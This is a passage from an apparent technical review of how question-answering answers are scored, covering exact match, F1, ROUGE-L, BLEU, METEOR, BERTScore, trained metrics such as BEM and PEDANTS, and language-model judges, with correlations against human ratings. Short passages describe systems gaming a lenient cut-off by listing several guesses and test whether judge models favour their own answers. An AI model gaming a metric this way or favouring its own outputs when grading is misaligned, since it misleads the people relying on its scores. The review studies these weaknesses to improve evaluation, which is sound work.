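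Yang and colleagues addressed this by labeling each answer "yes", "no" or "depends" and giving a bonus for words shared with a reference that has the same label. On answers to Chinese search questions, adding the bonus to the overlap score ROUGE-L raised its correlation with human ratings on yes-or-no questions from 0.49 to 0.54. The gain may be small partly because the bonus only raises the scores of answers with the right label, so the wrong answer about routers keeps its high score. The method also requires someone to label the references and the system to label its own answers.

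A language model judge can apply the condition without labels. *H2HMem* (2026), a test of AI memory, instructs its judge to give 0 to any answer that says "yes" where the reference says "no".

The best-known condition for numbers is DROP's requirement that they match. *IIRC* (2020), a dataset of questions whose passages omit some of the needed information, adopted it unchanged. AllenNLP's implementation requires only one number in common, so "14 April 1911" still gets credit against "14 April 1912" because both contain 14. It also doesn't recognise numbers written as words, so "five items" keeps its 0.5 against "three items". The condition would not lower the score of either numerical error in the table at the start of this section.

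The same condition can also lower the scores of correct answers. "Two goals" would get 0.5 against "2 goals" under SQuAD's rules but gets 0 under DROP's, because the program recognizes only "2" as a number. Rules about numbers or yes-or-no answers don't address errors such as "Laurel" in place of "Lauren".

A minimum F1 applies to every kind of answer, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Bulian and colleagues' raters accepted "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers" and rejected "O notation" for "Big O notation", though both have an F1 of 0.8. Most of the wrong answers in the first table score higher than many correct ones, so a minimum high enough to exclude them would also exclude many good answers.

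The choice of cut-off also strongly affects the results. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared several automatic scores with human judgements of 450 answers, each rated by four people. How well the F1 version of ROUGE-L agreed with those judgements depended heavily on the cut-off, and a badly chosen one gave almost every answer the same verdict. Ho and colleagues likewise note that the cut-off can change how well F1 correlates with human judgements.

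A cut-off can even increase the reward for hedging. If a program counts every answer with an F1 of at least 0.5 as correct, a list of three one-word guesses that includes the right one gets full marks instead of half. With the cut-off of 0.2 that worked best on SQuAD, a system could list nine such guesses and still get full marks.

*Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* avoids all of these problems by reporting only EM on ROPES, citing Chen and colleagues' result. This loses little on ROPES, because the answers average about 1.4 words and come straight from the text. With free-form answers, using EM alone would bring back all the losses described in the previous section.

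## Other overlap scores and trained metrics

Several scores besides EM and F1 work without a large language model. Some add reference answers or count shared words differently, some compare word meanings, and the most elaborate are small models trained on people's ratings.

One answer from NarrativeQA, a set of questions on the plots of books and films, is a good test for all of these metrics. The passage describes two men, "who are drug dealers", arriving to collect a package, and the question is who comes to pick it up. The references are "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer", and a system answered "two men". Chen and colleagues rated this answer 5 out of 5 in their 2019 paper, but EM and F1 both give it 0.

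### Alias lists

The cheapest repair keeps the metric and adds references. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each reference in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alternative name it listed. "Timothy Donald Cook", for example, gained "Tim Cook". For TriviaQA they used the aliases that its makers had already collected from Wikipedia. They then rescored a system that had to find its own passages in Wikipedia, which is why its SQuAD scores are so low:

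| Dataset | References per question, before and after | EM before | EM after | Newly accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.7, 13.0 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 48 of 50 |
| TriviaQA | 1.0, 14.0 | 49.9 | 54.7 | 50 of 50 |
| SQuAD | 1.0, 5.6 | 18.9 | 19.6 | 47 of 50 |

TriviaQA gained most because 93% of its answers are names of people, places and other things that a database lists. Only 32% of SQuAD's reference answers had any alias.

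The longer lists rarely caused a wrong answer to be marked correct in this test, but they do contain errors. Freebase listed "France" as another name for "Paris", which is wrong when the question asks for a city. Another question asked for the nickname of Everton football club, and the list for "the people's club" included "Everton F. C.", so a system could have got full marks for repeating part of the question.

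*Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) still uses alias lists to score TriviaQA and NQ-Open, accepting a match with any listed name. Alias lists can't help with "two men", because that phrase describes these drug dealers only in this story.

### Containment match and token recall

Containment match checks only whether the reference appears inside the candidate. It doesn't penalize length, so "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" gets full marks when the reference is "1995". The score has several names. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses "exact match recall" for a version that checks for each of several short references and reports the share that appear in the candidate.

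The same leniency also accepts wrong answers. "Not compatible with Mac" contains "compatible with Mac", and a list of ten guesses passes if one of them is right. If the program searches for characters rather than whole words, it will find "art" in "party". Containment match can also be too strict, because one extra word inside a name breaks the match.

Token recall avoids that last problem by counting the reference's tokens wherever they occur in the candidate. The MITRE group used essentially the same score in 2000, and it came back into favour when language models began answering in sentences. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), Adlakha and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Two people judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how well each metric's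 scores correlated with those judgements. Several of the metrics are explained later.

| Metric | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Token recall | 0.60 |
| BEM | 0.54 |
| Containment match | 0.53 |
| METEOR | 0.48 |
| F1 | 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 |
| EM | 0.27 |

Correct answers averaged 0.45 on F1 and 0.85 on recall. Wrong answers also scored higher on recall, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.10 on F1, so recall gives them more undeserved credit. But the gap between right and wrong answers was 0.62 on recall and only 0.35 on F1, which is why recall did better overall.

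Recall also changed which system looked best. On Natural Questions, FiD, a model trained specifically for the dataset, had an F1 of 53.9 and Llama 2 had 9.8, but Llama 2 had the higher recall, 59.3 to 54.5. The human ratings didn't cover FiD, so it isn't certain that Llama 2 was better. Recall favours the wordier model, because extra text can never lower it and will sometimes include the right word by luck.

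To penalize wordy answers that add unsupported claims, Adlakha and colleagues paired recall with K-Precision, the share of the candidate's tokens that appear in the passage the model was given. When asked where the band One Direction are from, GPT-3.5 gave the reference answer, "London, England", then added a claim about Mullingar that wasn't in the passage. Recall is 1, but the addition lowers K-Precision. On 544 answers that people had checked against the passage, K-Precision correlated with their judgements at 0.50. F1 between answer and passage correlated at −0.10, because a short answer covers little of a long passage even if it is faithful.

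A system can still do well on both scores by copying out the whole passage. This gives it a K-Precision of 1, and also a recall of 1 if the reference came from that passage. The two scores also don't help with "two men", which has a K-Precision of 1 and a recall of 0.

*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) adapts the pair to answers made up of several points. It checks whether the answer includes every reference point and whether the source documents discuss every point in the answer.

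Newer evidence also favours recall over F1 for wordy answers. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave four language models between one and five documents about invented events and scored 171,228 answers. When the documents came from different genres, such as news and blogs, adding more of them raised the share of answers that a language model judge marked correct, from 53% to 77% for the smallest model. Recall rose too, but EM and F1 drifted down because the answers got longer. Part of the agreement between recall and the judge is built in, however, because the judge was told to accept an answer, when in doubt, if it contained the reference.

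### BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR

Question answering researchers use three older scores from machine translation and summarisation. All three count shared words, but two take word order into account and the third accepts synonyms.

BLEU measures precision on sequences of consecutive words. BLEU-1 uses single words, and BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of the precisions for sequences of one, two, three and four words. If the candidate's c words are fewer than the reference's r words, BLEU multiplies the result by e^(1 − r/c) to discourage very short answers. A geometric mean is 0 if any of the precisions is 0, so BLEU-4 is normally 0 for an answer that doesn't share four consecutive words with the reference, which makes it a poor choice for answers of two or three words.

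ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the largest number of words that occur in both answers in the same order, with or without other words between them. If its length is L, then

precision = L / candidate tokens

recall = L / reference tokens

and ROUGE-L combines the two as F1 does, sometimes with extra weight on recall. With equal weights, "Croatia beat France" now gets 0.33 against "France beat Croatia", where F1 gives 1. But "September 8, 2010" drops from 1 to 0.67 against "8 September 2010", although the date is right. A missing "not" still costs very little, and "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" keeps its 0.93.

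METEOR matches two words if they are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. It can match "wetlands" with "wetland", which F1 treats as different words. Its synonyms come from WordNet, an English dictionary database, so in this form it works only for English. METEOR also gives recall more weight than precision.

Chen and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of free-form answers to questions from two datasets, NarrativeQA and a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations from SemEval, a series of shared tasks. They collected the ratings in the same way as their ROPES ratings. For the SemEval questions, they had a model write its own answer and used the correct option as the reference. The last column covers the extractive ROPES answers discussed earlier.

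| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.64 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.57 | – |
| BLEU-1 | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |
| BLEU-4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| F1 | – | – | 0.59 |

Every score did worse on SemEval, where many answers have no words in common with the passage or the question. One reference answer says that people threw away some old batteries because "they were no longer useful", which could be worded in many other ways. METEOR did best on both sets, and Chen and colleagues recommended it for free-form answers in 2019, when models wrote short answers. On the longer answers that Adlakha and colleagues collected, METEOR was only 0.01 ahead of F1. It also gives "two men" a score of 0, as do ROUGE-L and BLEU.

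### Bonuses for entities

Yang and colleagues also added a bonus for entities such as names, dates and amounts, similar to their yes-or-no bonus in the last section. Someone lists the entities a good answer should contain, and each one found in the candidate adds its length, times a weight, to the numerator and denominator of both precision and recall. On 2,500 answers to Chinese search questions, the two bonuses together raised ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings from 0.50 to 0.57. For questions about entities, the correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

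Their own example shows how weak the correction can be. The question asks how long the Qin dynasty took to unify China, and the correct answer is ten years. A candidate that includes this figure has a ROUGE-L of 0.45, while a shorter one that omits it has 0.53. Yang and colleagues say the better answer moves ahead only if the weight exceeds 2.6, but they used a weight of 1 in their tests. The bonuses didn't always help BLEU either. When Yang and colleagues averaged scores over 30 questions at a time, the adapted BLEU-4 agreed with people less well than the original did (0.65 against 0.68).

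### BERTScore

BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. The language model BERT turns each word of the candidate and reference answers into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other answer, measuring similarity by the angle between their vectors. The average similarity over the candidate's words is the precision, the average over the reference's words is the recall, and the two combine into an F1.

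BERTScore compares word vectors, so it can give credit for paraphrases without a dictionary, but similar vectors don't guarantee similar meanings. Pairs such as "more" and "less" or "Wednesday" and "Thursday" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors are close together. BERTScore therefore gives "less" a high score against "more", which probably explains much of F1's lead on ROPES. It would give "two men" more than 0, but it would also give "two women" more than 0.

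Chen and colleagues gave BERT the passage and question along with each answer, so that the vectors would reflect that context. The correlation rose by about 0.01 on the two free-form sets, which could be chance, and fell by 0.01 on ROPES.

It is also hard to decide from a BERTScore whether an answer is correct, because the scores fall in a narrow range. In *PEDANTS (Precise Evaluations of Diverse Answer Nominee Text for Skinflints)*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) found that most answers to ROPES questions scored above 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.80, BERTScore matched human judgments on 77% of answers, while F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 matched them on 96%. *CLEV* (2025) reports that BERTScore tends to overestimate how well language models answer questions, while EM severely underestimates it.

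### Metrics trained on ratings

A trained metric learns from examples that people have already rated. The four best known differ in what they take as input besides the two answers, and in what they learned from:

| Metric | Other input | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic answer similarity | none | sentence pairs rated for similarity |
| LERC | question and passage | rated answers from six datasets |
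| BEM | question | 9,090 rated answers to SQuAD questions |
| PEDANTS | question | BEM's data and 3,989 examples generated by GPT-4 |

Only LERC takes the passage as input, so only LERC could work out that the two men are the drug dealers.

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) introduced semantic answer similarity in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*. The metric uses a language model trained to rate how similar two sentences are, but applies it to two answers. Unlike BERTScore, the model processes both answers together. When the reference was "40,000" plant species and the answer was "tens of thousands", the metric gave a score of 0.55 and people gave 0.50.

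Risch and colleagues tested semantic answer similarity on pairs of SQuAD annotators' answers. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for pairs with no words in common, all of which F1 scores as zero. For the other pairs it was 0.75, compared with 0.60 for F1. On systems' answers from NQ-Open, the correlation fell to 0.31 for pairs with no words in common and 0.54 for the rest. The lower figure matters more because it covers 85% of the NQ-Open pairs.

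#### LERC

To train a metric on answers rather than general sentences, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) collected ratings from 1 to 5 for about 40,000 answers in *MOCHA*, at a cost of about $6,000. The answers were model outputs and reference answers translated into another language and back. Their metric, LERC, is a BERT model trained first on multiple-choice questions and then to predict these ratings.

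In the main test, the researchers held out each of the six datasets in turn and trained LERC on the other five. On the held-out datasets, LERC's average correlation with human ratings was 0.75, against 0.62 for METEOR, 0.50 for ROUGE-L and 0.45 for BERTScore. The researchers also wrote 200 pairs of similar answers in which one was better, such as "Taylor appreciates Kendall" and "Kendall appreciates Taylor". LERC scored the better answer higher 80% of the time, compared with 66% for BERTScore, about 58% for METEOR and 50% for guessing.

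LERC made surprisingly little use of the passage. A version trained on only the two answers, without the multiple-choice practice, reached 0.74 on the development questions, compared with 0.755 for the full version. In one story, children rescue "a gypsy boy, Pablo" from a trap, and the reference answer is "Pablo". People rated the answer "A gypsy kid" 4.6 out of 5, but LERC scored it 1. "Two men" needs the same kind of inference, so LERC might well fail there too. LERC can also score wrong answers far too high. For a question about someone's age, it gave "19" a perfect score when the reference was "18".

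LERC's results on other material vary. Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, compared metrics on three sets of 200 answers about summaries. LERC was right on 85%, 88% and 88.5% of them, and F1, with the best cut-off for each set, on 84%, 79.5% and 91%. LERC was clearly better only where people had written the reference summaries in their own words, while F1 did about as well or better where programs had copied most of the text. F1 with a tuned cut-off also beat LERC, by 84% to 82%, on the SQuAD near misses that Bulian and colleagues had people rate.

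#### BEM

Bulian and colleagues used their ratings to train their own metric, BEM (BERT matching). Given a question, a reference and a candidate, it estimates the probability that the candidate is equivalent to the reference. It matched people's judgments on 89% to 90% of near misses, 5 to 7 points better than F1 with a tuned cut-off.

Adding the question helped BEM only a little. On XLNet's answers, its accuracy was 89.3% with the answers alone, 90.7% with the question added and 89.5% with the passage added as well. Bulian and colleagues found that only 2% or 3% of a random sample of 100 examples needed a close look at the passage, so a model had few chances to learn from it. BEM also depends less than F1 on having several references. Going from one reference to all of them raised systems' BEM scores by about 4 points and their F1 scores by 7.5.

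BEM's totals for the three SQuAD systems were within 1.4 points of the human score, but it was no better than F1 at comparing the top two. It put Luke 1.0 points ahead of XLNet, while people found a difference of 0.1.

In a first test on other data, BEM agreed with the researchers on 87% of 300 NQ-Open answers that didn't match a reference. But in *CFMatch*, a forerunner of the PEDANTS paper, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) found that BEM disagreed with people on 702 of 1,688 ROPES answers. For example, it accepted "less" for "more" and "planet B" for "planet A". It did far worse than EM, which wrongly rejected 102 of the same answers. BEM was trained on SQuAD, where a wrong answer is seldom the exact opposite of the right one. Bulian and colleagues also warn that BEM usually accepts added details in model-generated answers, even if the model made them up.

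#### PEDANTS

PEDANTS is much smaller than the other three. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The features include F1, precision and recall, the words themselves, the type of question ("who", "when" and so on), and which of seven marking rules applies. Li and colleagues adapted the rules from quiz competitions. One allows well-known alternative names, and another requires exact dates. In effect, PEDANTS can require more overlap for a "when" question than for a "who" question.

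PEDANTS takes up 5 MB and scores 10,000 answers in a minute on an ordinary processor. The next table shows how often each metric matched human judgments in Li and colleagues' tests. The RoBERTa metric in the table is a larger language model trained on the same examples as PEDANTS.

| Dataset | Answers from | F1 | BERTScore | LERC | RoBERTa | PEDANTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | GPT-3.5 | 58.9 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 90.6 | 89.3 |
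| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 68.0 | 76.2 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 90.5 |
| CoQA | Llama 2 70B | 78.3 | 36.1 | 70.6 | 67.6 | 78.4 |
| MS MARCO | Llama 2 70B | 48.6 | 83.0 | 59.4 | 84.1 | 80.5 |
| MOCHA | GPT-2 | 79.1 | 24.3 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 67.2 |

On the first four datasets, PEDANTS is either the best of the five or within four points of the best, but it is barely better than F1 on CoQA and worse than F1 on MOCHA. LERC has an advantage on MOCHA because it was trained on that data. BERTScore's results range from 24% to 83%, probably because it accepted nearly every answer, which works only when most of the answers are right.

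PEDANTS often fails to match dates written in different formats, such as "Feb, 2018" and "02/2018", and it rejects "Reduce display luminosity" when the reference answer is "Dim the screen brightness". Li and colleagues also tested all their metrics on 504 difficult answers from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, half of them correct. None agreed with the expert rulings more than 50% of the time, and EM reached 50% only because it rejected every answer.

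### Use since 2025

Most of these tests used systems that are now several years old, and recent papers use the metrics more often than they check them. *MinosEval* (2025) uses BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, BEM and PEDANTS as baselines, but the last two work only on its English datasets. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses EM, F1, ROUGE-L and vector similarity alongside a language model judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE for 737 written answers, but only as measures of resemblance, and uses language model judges to assess correctness. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) considers models that decide whether one statement follows from another as a cheaper substitute for such judges.

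*ListQA* (2026) has one of the few recent comparisons with human graders, who marked 3,313 items from lists that language models had written. Accepting items with a ROUGE-1 score of at least 0.5 matched the graders' decisions 89.3% of the time, and a language model judge matched them 92.8% of the time. ROUGE-1 counts single shared words, and its usual form is the same as token F1, as Deutsch and Roth point out. List items are mostly short, which suits word counting, but a lead of 3.5 points is small for a judge that costs much more to run.

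## Asking a language model to judge the answer

Unlike BEM, LERC and PEDANTS, a large language model can mark answers without training on rated examples, because a developer can describe the task in a prompt. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge, and several studies in earlier sections used one to decide which answers were correct.

### What the judge receives and returns

The procedure has three steps:

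1. A program fills in a template with the question, the reference answer or answers, and the candidate. Some templates also include the passage.
2. The template tells the model which labels it may return, usually "correct" and "incorrect".
3. The program finds the label in the model's reply and turns it into a score.

The prompt can be very short. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT a question about Beijing's former name, the reference "Peking" and the candidate "Jicheng", followed by "Is candidate correct?" Ho and colleagues wrote a longer prompt, with instructions to accept an answer that matches the reference or is a valid alternative, and to consult the passage if the case is unclear. It also has six worked examples, including one where "American" counts as correct when the reference is "United States".

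A language model can judge an answer without relying on shared words. A model trained on some Chinese history can accept "Jicheng", and one given the passage about the package could identify the "two men" as the drug dealers.

Some judges give partial credit. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a scale of 0 for no agreement with the reference, 2 for partial and 4 for exact, and divides the result by 4. It prompts the judge twice, swapping the order of the reference and the candidate, because a model may rate an answer higher because of its position in the prompt. The final score is the average of the two, so one "exact" and one "partial" give (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

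Other judges may decline to give a verdict, which is a problem if the program then leaves those answers out. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct.

Since exact matches are nearly always right, a program can run EM first and send the judge only the answers that don't match. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) does this for questions that a model answers by searching. The number of answers left to judge depends on the model being scored. In Ho and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B matched a reference on 61.0% of the questions in one dataset, which would leave 39.0% for the judge, while Mixtral 8x7B matched on only 0.1% of DROP questions.

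Ho and colleagues also had their judges mark every answer, to see whether the shortcut changed the totals. For seven of their eight models, the difference was always less than one point. Mixtral's DROP score rose by up to 3.6 points, but the shortcut had exempted almost none of its answers from judging, so something else must have changed between the two runs.

### How closely judges agree with people

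Ho and colleagues' study is the most detailed test of LLM judges on reading comprehension. They took about 1,000 questions each from DROP, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (whose questions also require facts from several articles) and Quoref (which tests whether a system can tell who or what an expression refers to). Eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Mistral, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, answered the questions. Three newer models judged the answers.

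To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled the answers to 200 of the questions, 50 from each dataset. They dropped 39 questions because the reference was wrong. That left 161 questions with eight answers each, or 1,288 answers. The table shows the average correlation with their labels:

| Method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 |
| F1, cut-off at 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
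| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

(A correlation of 0.85 doesn't mean that the judge agreed with people on 85% of the answers.)

Changing the F1 cut-off doesn't close the gap. Raising it to 0.8 reduces the correlation to 0.24. Lowering it to 0.3, the best of the six cut-offs that Ho and colleagues tried, raises the correlation to 0.45, which is still well below that of the weakest judge.

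The correlation reported for EM may be too low. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the labelled sample matched a reference exactly, so its EM correlation is undefined and the average covers only the other seven models. Ho and colleagues attribute this to small additions, such as "93.5%" for "93.5". But the model's answers matched a reference exactly 61.0% of the time on Quoref as a whole, so a random sample with 50 Quoref questions would almost certainly have included some matches. The sample therefore seems to contain too many answers that fail EM. The language-model judges marked the same answers, so their lead is probably real, but it might be smaller on a representative sample.

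The best judge was much less reliable on one kind of answer:

| Answer type | Answers | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 | 1.00 |
| Number | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 464 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 160 | 0.86 |
| Place | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job | 72 | 0.35 |

Each question has eight answers, so the perfect result for dates comes from only two questions and the poor result for jobs from nine. Still, the errors on jobs follow a pattern, in which the judge accepted answers that the human annotators rejected for leaving out professions or adding them. For example, it accepted "hip hop artist" when the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician". When a question asked which profession two people shared, and the reference was "actor", it accepted a list of five professions.

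### Prompts and self-preference

Ho and colleagues then varied the prompt. Here are the correlations for each judge:

| Prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, six examples | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Two examples | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| No examples | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Different wording | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| No passage | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that the prompt has little effect. That is fair for Qwen, but Mistral's correlation varies by 0.14 across prompts, more than the difference between Mistral and Llama under the original prompt. All three judges did better without the passage. They suggest that comparing two short answers is so simple that extra text doesn't help.

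A judge might also favour its own answers. To test this, Ho and colleagues had four of the answering models judge their own answers that EM had marked wrong, and counted how often a model accepted one that six other judges all rejected. Llama 3.1 8B did this for 5.8% of these answers, and the other three models for less than 1%. For example, Llama 3.1 8B accepted "Abigail" as Abigail's nickname, where the reference was "Abby".

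Ho and colleagues report no self-preference, and the rates are low for three of the models. But their test doesn't distinguish between Llama 3.1 8B preferring its own answers and being too lenient with every model's. They could have separated the two by checking how often Llama alone accepts other models' wrong answers.

The study has other limits. Only one person labelled each answer, although the two annotators could discuss unclear cases, so we don't know how often a second person would have disagreed. All the models were open, and the ones that produced the answers were released in 2023 and 2024. The correlations also leave out questions with wrong references, so they don't show how a judge handles a bad reference.

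### A larger model that scored lower

Using a judge can change which system comes out ahead. Ho and colleagues' results for two models from the same family are the clearest example:

| Dataset | Model | EM | F1 | Qwen 2.5 72B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen 2 7B | 41.2 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen 2 72B | 38.4 | 55.0 | 91.5 |
| DROP | Qwen 2 7B | 18.1 | 27.1 | 48.5 |
| DROP | Qwen 2 72B | 13.9 | 25.6 | 78.3 |

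On both datasets, the smaller model scores slightly higher on EM and F1, but the larger one scores higher with the judge, by 9.1 points on HotpotQA and 29.8 on DROP. The larger model also scores higher on both datasets with the Llama and Mistral judges, so the result doesn't depend on a Qwen model grading Qwen's answers.

The reversal comes from correct answers that fail exact match (EM) because of their form. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted about 86% of the larger model's answers that failed EM and 70% of the smaller model's.

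### Long answers

The early evidence against judges came from long answers. Kamalloo and colleagues prompted InstructGPT without examples and looked at the 86 answers that people rejected. They found that 47 contained information they could not trace to any source. When used as the judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 answers, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

These mistakes affected the ranking. The InstructGPT judge scored the version without examples 9.3 points higher than the version with 64 examples, while people scored it lower. Even so, the judge's ranking of the 12 systems was much closer to the human ranking than those from EM or F1. Its Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.75, about twice that of F1.

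Long answers can also make a judge too strict. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge five systems' answers to Natural Questions. It agreed with people on 93.6% of the short answers from FiD, but on only 69.5% of the answers from Bing Chat, which were long and full of extra information. On the Bing Chat answers, containment match agreed with people 82.3% of the time, and a second person agreed with the human judgments 95.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 gave Bing Chat the lowest score of the five systems, although people placed it in the top two.

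The prompt greatly affected the accuracy of this older judge, GPT-3.5. Telling it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers to 80.4% but lowered its accuracy on FiD's answers to 90.2%. Asking it to give reasons for its verdict lowered its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers to 55.6%.

Recent checks on longer answers also differ in the direction of the errors they found. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It rejected a correct answer in 10.8% of cases and accepted a wrong one in 0.9%, so it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, compared with 72.0% when people marked the answers.

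By contrast, *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, found that GPT-5.4 and people agreed only slightly more than chance when scoring individual answers for correctness. Their weighted kappa was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 also gave higher scores, averaging 1.44 out of 2 compared with 1.24 from people. A model that judges well on one task may therefore need to be checked again on another.

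### When the reference and the judge disagree

Wang and colleagues report a case in which GPT-3.5 accepted a wrong answer. Asked for the first chief minister of West Bengal, a system named Bidhan Chandra Roy, but the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. They suggest that GPT-3.5 may have relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on thirteen judges. They replaced the reference for each question with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then wrote one sentence that gave the original answer and one that gave the replacement, and told the judge to mark both against the reference it had. When the reference is the replacement, the judge should pass the sentence that contains it and fail the other.

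The drop was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the share of correct verdicts when the replacement was a random answer from the same dataset:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |

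A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that relied only on its own knowledge would score 0% with the replaced references. Qwen 2.5 72B, the best judge in Ho and colleagues' study, scored below 50%. The judges' most common error was to reject a sentence that agreed with the reference.

The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given, so the judges could follow the instructions. Larger models were no better than smaller ones, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 did much better, so newer judges may largely be free of this weakness.

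Whether ignoring the reference is a weakness depends on what the test is for. If the reference is out of date, a judge that ignores it may reach the right verdict. But in reading comprehension the passage decides what is correct, even when it is fiction or contradicts common knowledge, so a judge that relies on what it learned in training no longer tests whether the system can answer from the passage. Running EM first would protect short answers that match the reference exactly, because they would never reach the judge. It wouldn't have helped here, since the candidates were full sentences.

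Feng and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which a judge trusts an incomplete list of references too much. They took 998 of the answers that Wang and colleagues had collected from five systems, and had people check 400 of them against the facts without seeing the references. The table covers the 384 answers that people could label correct or incorrect. It gives the average score of the wrong answers, which should be 0, and the average credit that correct answers lost, which should also be 0:

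| Method | Score of wrong answers | Credit lost by correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Containment match | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| BEM | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| PEDANTS | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The yes-or-no judge accepts only slightly more wrong answers than EM and rejects far fewer correct ones, but it still rejects about a fifth of the correct answers. Feng and colleagues had traced most such rejections in earlier data to incomplete references.

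The FactForm method gives full marks to an answer that matches a reference in meaning, unless the answer also contains a serious factual error. It checks other answers against a short note based on Wikipedia. The program searches Wikipedia using only the question, so a wrong answer can't influence what it finds. If the note doesn't settle it, the judge can fall back on its own knowledge, but an answer accepted this way gets less than full marks. FactForm recovers many of the correct answers that the yes-or-no judge rejects, but also accepts a few more wrong ones. It suits general knowledge better than reading comprehension, where Wikipedia may contradict the passage.

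### Scoring lists item by item

The mistakes on job titles are examples of a wider problem with answers that have several parts. A judge that must call a whole list correct or incorrect has no good label for one that is mostly right. *ListQA* reports that verdicts on whole lists agree poorly with people's, because a judge tends to accept a list when most of it looks plausible. It therefore scores each item separately:

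1. A program splits the reference and the candidate into items.
2. It pairs each candidate item with at most one reference item, choosing the pairs that share the most words overall.
3. The judge marks each pair as correct or incorrect. Any candidate item left without a partner is incorrect.
4. Precision is the share of candidate items that are correct, recall is the number of correct items divided by the number of reference items, and F1 combines them as usual.

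The reference answer to one question lists the four Academy Awards that the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won. One model named all four and added Best Visual Effects, which the film didn't win. Its precision is 4/5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.89. Another model named the same four and three wrong ones, for an F1 of 8/11, or 0.73. A judge that could only answer yes or no would have to mark each list as entirely right or entirely wrong.

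DROP's program pairs items in a similar way but then scores each pair by its shared words. *ListQA* uses word overlap only to pair items and leaves differences in wording to the judge. The pairing was correct for 3,303 of the 3,313 items that people checked. Over 571 complete lists, the resulting F1 correlated at 0.97 with an F1 based on human marks and was slightly lower on average.

The pairing also saves money. Comparing each of five candidate items with each of four reference items would take 20 calls to the judge, but pairing them first reduces this to four. *ListQA* has 9,045 questions with at least three items in each reference, so marking one model's complete lists still takes more than 27,000 calls.

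### Changing the judge

An LLM judge may give the same answer different scores, whereas EM and F1 always give it the same score as long as the program stays the same. Wang and colleagues warn that their results can't be fully reproduced because OpenAI frequently updates its models.

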